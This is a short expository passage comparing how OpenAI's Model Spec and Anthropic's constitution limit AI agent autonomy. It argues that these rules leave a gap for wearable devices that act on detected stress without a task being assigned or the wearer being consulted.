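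Leading AI developers have published rules that address part of this gap. The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, required agents to keep to an agreed scope of autonomy. The scope covers which intermediate goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, such as spending money or sharing data, and when the agent must stop for approval. This is close to standing permission with limits. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should be especially careful before potentially destructive actions, because pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay then. For long tasks, the constitution also encourages Claude to keep working where it can and to make its choices clear and easy to reverse.

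Both documents assume that someone has given the AI a task. Being stressed doesn't assign one, so there is no agreed scope unless the wearer sets it beforehand. The rules also apply only to the developers' own models, not to everything a company builds around them. A manufacturer could use a few lines of ordinary code to cancel a meeting whenever a detector registers stress, with no language model involved in deciding whether to ask the wearer first.
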